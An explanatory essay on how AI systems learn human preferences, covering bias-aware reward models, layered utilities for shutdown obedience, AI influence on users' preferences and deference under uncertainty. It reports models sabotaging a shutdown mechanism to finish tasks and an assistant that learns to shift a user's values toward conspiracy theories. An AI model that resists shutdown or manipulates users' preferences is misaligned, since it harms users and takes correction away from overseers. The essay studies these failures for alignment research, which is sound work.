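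The program considers many possible people and gives more weight to those who would probably have made the choices it observed. In one test, the person went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once, and the program put the probability that she preferred the café at 59%. A version that did not account for this kind of impatience inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people routes like Alice's or Beth's, along with earlier trips to the café. The explanations these people rated highest were that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it.

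The woman who asked for less news may be like Alice. At noon she cares more about a good night's sleep, but at midnight she clicks on the headlines because they are one tap away. If the program explained her clicks this way, the assistant would follow her request.

Biases can even be informative. Beth's detour shows that she prefers the café and also that doughnuts tempt her, whereas a perfectly patient person would have taken the shortest route. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites earlier work in which human irrationality, correctly modelled, helped a machine infer rewards. Uncertainty can help too, according to *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), which studies people who must trade off two kinds of mistake. Suppose the woman opens a news alert at night only when she thinks there is more than a 20% chance it is urgent.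 At 20%, opening the alert and ignoring it must be equally bad in expectation, so missing urgent news is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as bad for her as a needless interruption. If she always knew which alerts were urgent, her choices wouldn't reveal that ratio.

A more recent method works on the data that train chatbots. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let β, the measure of how reliably people choose, vary from one comparison to the next. A language model estimates the probability D that a person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then

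β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ sets how much suspicion is too much and k, here, sets how sharply β falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. When one answer's reward is 2 higher, the reward model then expects people to choose it 88% of the time in the first case and 51% in the second, so a suspicious choice has almost no influence on what it learns.

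Horter and colleagues tried this on two sets of questions that tend to trigger biases, with artificial labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Their method produced chatbots that were significantly less likely to prefer biased answers and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But these questions came with a right or least biased answer, which Horter and colleagues also used to choose θ and k, and the woman's request has no such answer to check against. Their formula also keeps β above zero, so a choice can count for less but never as evidence for the opposite preference.

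The approach depends on knowing which choices are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't settle that. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a few actions often fit several sets of preferences. Beth, for example, might have been heading to a noodle shop on her route without knowing it had closed. The woman who asked for less late news might really enjoy it, and have asked only because a friend called it a bad habit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that even the usual formula for imperfect choosers assumes a lot, because a person would have to know the exact value of every action to choose with exactly the probabilities it gives.

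A defender can reply that people often know their own mistakes. The woman could say the next morning whether she regrets reading the news, and her answer would be good evidence if she has a settled view. Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences beneath their biases. But the gamblers whose weight on losses depended on the gains they had recently seen may not have had a true preference for the machine to recover.

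### Making the reward depend on context

Sotala proposes that values are concepts to which the brain attaches good or bad feelings, and that these feelings depend on context. Rats normally dislike very salty food but want and like it when they are short of salt. A person walking alone at night may dread a street she enjoys by day. A reward model can allow for this by taking context as an input, so that the same news story can score differently at noon and at midnight.

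The result depends on which behaviour the developers fit the model to. Suppose the woman opens 20% of the news stories she sees by day and 50% of those she sees at night. A model fitted to her clicks, with the hour as an input, would correctly predict that she clicks more at night. The assistant would then show her more news at night, when she had asked for less, and so do more harm than if it had used a single score for all hours.

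Developers could instead treat her request as part of the context. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) analyse a robot that should obey its user when she tells it to switch off or to stay on. They assume that her preference about switching off doesn't depend on the robot's task. If being off has one fixed value, it is either always better or always worse than being on, so the robot will sometimes switch itself off without being told to or resist being switched off. They prove that the robot can obey both instructions, whatever its task, only if the value of being off depends on which instruction she gave.

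A robot may fail to learn this from data. If the records leave out the instruction, it learns whatever people wanted in most cases. Likewise, if 80 of the woman's recorded preferences are for news by day and 20 are for quiet at night, but nobody recorded the hour, the assistant will learn that she likes news.

Benavoli and colleagues suggest building in the value of obedience and learning only the values of tasks. In the woman's case, the developers could make her request lower the score of every story after ten o'clock. That would respect her request, but only because the developers had decided that it outweighs her clicks. They would still have to decide how long it lasts. A context-dependent reward can store both her daytime and midnight preferences, but it doesn't determine which the assistant should serve.

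### Several utility functions, or ranked layers

A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences, and Benavoli and colleagues show that a machine can learn such a set. In their simulation, a simulated person judges options by two hidden utility functions and may answer that neither option is better. From 100 such choices among 60 options, their program recovered both functions, except for differences that don't affect how each function ranks the options.

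Suppose the woman cares about being informed and about resting. She might rate three ways to spend the evening like this:

| Option | Being informed | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines at midnight | 8 | 2 |
| A news summary at seven | 8 | 5 |
| Music, with no news | 3 | 9 |

The summary keeps her as well informed as the midnight headlines and is better for her rest, so the assistant can safely replace the headlines with it. The assistant can't choose between the summary and music on her behalf, because the summary keeps her better informed but music is better for her rest. It should offer both or ask her.

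Developers usually make people pick one answer, which hides this kind of conflict. If the woman has to choose between midnight headlines and music, she might weigh the two aims against each other. She would then choose headlines only if she gave being informed more than about 58% of the weight. If that weight varies between 40% and 70% from one evening to the next, her choices will change, and a machine that assumes a single utility function will treat the changes as errors. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want people to be able to say that they can't compare two answers.

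A machine that acts only where all the functions agree may rarely act. Its designers can reduce the problem by ranking the functions in layers, so that the machine compares options on the top layer first and uses a lower layer only to break ties. Benavoli and colleagues propose this for shutdown commands. With obedience in the top layer, the robot always puts obeying first, and it can still choose the better task among the options that obey. A large bonus for obeying would be less reliable. If a task can be worth up to 10, a bonus of 11 is enough to make the robot stop, but if three such tasks are left, they may be worth 30 together, and the robot will carry on. An infinite bonus would leave the robot unable to compare tasks, since infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 7.

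No number of finished tasks can then make up for one act of disobedience. Such a scale, called non-Archimedean, violates the continuity axiom, so no ordinary utility function can represent it. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which several models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. They prove that layered preferences would rule out such sabotage in theory, but leave open how to build these preferences into a language model.

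Absolute priority causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive out for coffee, because any drive carries a small risk of killing someone. They reply that a shutdown command is clear, and that people can prepare for its consequences, as an airline does by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. A request for less news is much vaguer. If it had top priority, the assistant would hold back a flood warning at midnight, so its designers would need to rank emergencies above it.

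### Preferences that the machine can change

The assistant can also influence the woman's values. If it shows her news every night, she may come to want news every night. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such cases formally. It adds the person's "cognitive state", which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the machine's actions can change which state she is in.

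In the main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Before he has seen any, he rates being shown one at −100, but once he believes in them, he rates each further one at +100. If the assistant's score is the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time, showing him three theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is better than leaving him alone. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so the assistant can learn to change Bob's values without any intention to manipulate him.

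We can treat the woman's request the same way. Suppose she rates a night of headlines at −6 while she wants quiet. One such night gets her hooked, and she then rates each further night of headlines at +3. A night without headlines scores 0 and restores her wish for quiet. Over 30 nights, showing her headlines every night scores −6 + 29 × 3 = 81 by her ratings at the time. By her original rating, the same month scores 30 × −6 = −180.

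Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. Applied to this example, starting with a woman who wants quiet, they give these results:

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Headlines? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers on each night | Yes | Can reward changing her |
| Final reward | Hers at the end of the month | Yes | Ignores what she wanted before she changed |
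| Initial reward | Hers at the start | No | Can lock in her first preferences |
| Natural shifts | Hers as they would have developed without the assistant | No | Gives up on helping her preferences improve |
| Constrained real-time | Hers on each night, if the assistant leaves their development unchanged | No | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Hers tonight, ignoring later nights | No | Overlooks delayed harm |
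| Privileged reward | Those of one self the designer picks | Depends on the self | The designer has to know which self is right |
| Unambiguous desirability | All her possible selves', none of whom may end up worse off than under inaction | No | Often allows only inaction |

Developers already approximate several of these objectives, usually unintentionally. Carroll and colleagues liken maximising clicks over time in recommender systems to the real-time objective. They liken the usual training of chatbots to the final objective, because people judge an answer after it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

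Whether it is safe to count only her initial ratings depends on when the machine learned them. If it learned them after she was hooked, it would show her headlines every night and keep her hooked. This objective can also make a person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A machine that counted only his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

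A shorter planning horizon can help. Over two nights, the headlines score −6 + 3 = −3 by the woman's ratings at the time, so the assistant wouldn't show them. It would if it planned over four nights. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people with two possible reward functions who can't change back. If the changed person would give a higher average rating in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, a machine that adds up real-time ratings will change her, provided it plans far enough ahead. But a machine that plans only one step ahead misses delayed harms. For example, clickbait gets a click today but makes people trust the recommendations less tomorrow. Carroll and colleagues report that this problem was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

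These examples are invented, and Carroll and colleagues assume the machine knows how each self would rate everything. They answer that simple examples are enough to prove each objective can fail, and that their conclusion is stronger because the problem remains even with perfect knowledge. The mathematics can't show which influence is acceptable. The same numbers could describe a child who hates her first piano lesson and comes to love the piano, and most people would be glad someone had made her go.

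Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that machines will influence people and try to set limits. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and abstract values. In their proposal, the machine pursues its best estimate of a person's wellbeing under five constraints:

- It should not set her layers of preference against each other.
- She should endorse the outcome when she looks back on it.
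- It should shift her preferences only so far and so fast, compared with a baseline.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Several of these favour the woman's request. Her short-term want to read headlines at midnight conflicts with her practical goal of sleeping, and getting her hooked on them would change her preferences. Kanwal and Tran also cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US election, in which people who gave up Facebook consumed less news and reported greater wellbeing. Clicks on news may therefore be a poor guide to wellbeing in general.

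The proposal is still a sketch. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure a shift in preferences, how large a shift to allow and what baseline to use. Their formula for the speed limit also seems to cap how far her preferences are from the baseline at each moment, rather than how fast they change, so a machine could open up the whole permitted gap in one step. Looking back doesn't protect her by itself, because once she is hooked on news, she may endorse what hooked her. The other constraints have to keep her from getting hooked. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that if the baseline is bad, as with an addiction, limiting the machine's influence could prevent it from helping.

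### Norms, reasons and prohibitions

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. A good librarian, for example, can respect a reader's request without a theory of her true preferences. The proposal assumes that people can agree on how an assistant should behave more easily than anyone can work out what each user wants. One plausible standard is that an assistant should follow a user's explicit request until she withdraws it and shouldn't exploit a habit she is trying to break, in which case the woman's clicks would matter much less.

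Knowing the reasons for a preference also helps in cases that nobody foresaw. Sotala describes how American law once gave landowners everything above their land, to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Someone who knew only that landowners had preferred unlimited ownership could not have worked out that the change would do them little harm. Similarly, if the assistant knows that the woman wants less news because it keeps her awake, it can infer that a podcast about a war is also a bad idea at midnight, while tomorrow's weather forecast is probably fine.

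*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) extends this approach from single systems to the organisations and institutions around them. Kanwal and Tran say it uses detailed accounts of norms, roles and obligations to keep values consistent across those levels. They object that it describes what consistency should look like but not how to train a system to achieve it.

Prohibitions are easier to use in training. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that developers should ask people what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. Which answer is better depends on who is asking, what they know and how accuracy, tone and length interact. An error such as a false statement or a leaked password can often be checked on its own, and each new prohibition rules out more bad answers. Cheng presents no new experiments, but cites work in which a language model trained only with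 penalties for wrong reasoning did as well on mathematics tests as models trained with standard methods.

Mathematics is a favourable case because its answers are right or wrong. Judgements of harm are less stable, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that a change of wording can shift them a long way. A blank reply also breaks very few prohibitions, but it is useless. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to capture with negative rules, and would use prohibitions for safety, accuracy and consistency while learning the rest from preferences. The woman's request illustrates this division, because "no news after ten except emergencies" is a prohibition the assistant can follow, but "less news" requires it to judge how much is too much.

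AI companies already publish documents that combine rules with reasons. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models contains a short list of absolute prohibitions but relies mostly on explained reasons and the model's judgement. It discourages serving people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, which would favour the woman's request over her clicks.

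Publishing a standard doesn't show that a system meets it. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that its training method aligned them with values, although nobody had independently evaluated the method. They also complain that researchers often adopt "helpful, honest and harmless" as ready-made values without asking whether their data and tests reflect those values. But written standards have an advantage over a reward model's scores because outsiders can read the standards, object to them and test whether a system follows them.

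### Staying uncertain and open to correction

If nobody can be sure which target is right, a machine could keep track of several and let the person correct it. Benavoli and colleagues study this as an "assistance game", building on work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others. The machine tries to maximise the person's utility but has to learn it from her choices. It can act, do nothing or defer to her.

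Suppose the assistant notices the woman's clicks and considers lifting the limit on night news. It estimates a 60% chance that she has changed her mind, which would make lifting the limit worth 10, and a 40% chance that she is only giving in to temptation, which would make it worth −10. Keeping the limit is worth 0. Lifting it without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the assistant asks and she always answers correctly, it lifts the limit only when she has changed her mind, for an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she answers wrongly 20% of the time, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4, which is still better than lifting the limit without asking. Asking becomes the worse choice when she answers wrongly more than 40% of the time.

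If the assistant were certain that she had changed her mind, lifting the limit would be worth 10 and asking would be worth only 8, because she might wrongly say no. Benavoli and colleagues prove that for a machine with no uncertainty, deferring to a person who makes mistakes is never the best choice. If asking itself lowers the payoff at all, the machine won't defer even to someone who makes no mistakes. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 imperfect choices. The robot never deferred when it kept only its best estimate of the person's utility, but it often did when it also tracked its uncertainty.

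Forced choices make this worse. If a woman can't compare headlines with music, she may sometimes pick one and sometimes the other. She will then look error-prone, which gives the machine a reason to overrule her. If she can say she has no preference, the machine need not mistake her conflict for error.

The calculation assumes that she has a right answer to give. But she may say at noon that she wants to keep the limit and at midnight that she wants it gone. The assistant could then get whichever answer it wanted by choosing when to ask. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* also cites work suggesting that people can form a preference while stating it, so asking her may change the preference the assistant is trying to measure. Another problem, which Benavoli and colleagues leave for later work, is that she and the assistant may have different beliefs. If the assistant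 expects a storm and she doesn't, it may treat her refusal of the news as a mistake.

Deferring to her is still useful when she has no settled preference, because she stays free to decide and to change her mind. The assistant could ask her in the daytime, keep the limit until she answers, and make it easy to lift for a single night. This would limit the damage from a wrong guess, though it wouldn't discover her true utility function.

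A designer can combine several of these approaches, for instance by following norms, learning tastes within them and asking when the evidence conflicts. Each approach has a cost:

| Approach | What the assistant does about night news | What the approach gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Allow for mistakes | Follows her request if it attributes her clicks to temptation | Learning from behaviour alone, since someone has to say what counts as a mistake |
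| Make reward depend on context | Scores night news separately, and may show more of it if it learns from clicks | Simplicity, and any answer to which context should count |
| Use several functions or layers | Moves the news to seven o'clock and leaves other trade-offs to her | A complete ranking, or, with layers, trade-offs between them |
| Limit influence on preferences | Avoids getting her hooked | Some beneficial influence, and neutrality about which changes are good |
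| Follow norms and prohibitions | Keeps to her request until she withdraws it | Some fit to the individual, and a precise quantity to maximise |
| Stay uncertain | Keeps the limit and asks her in the daytime | Speed and independence |
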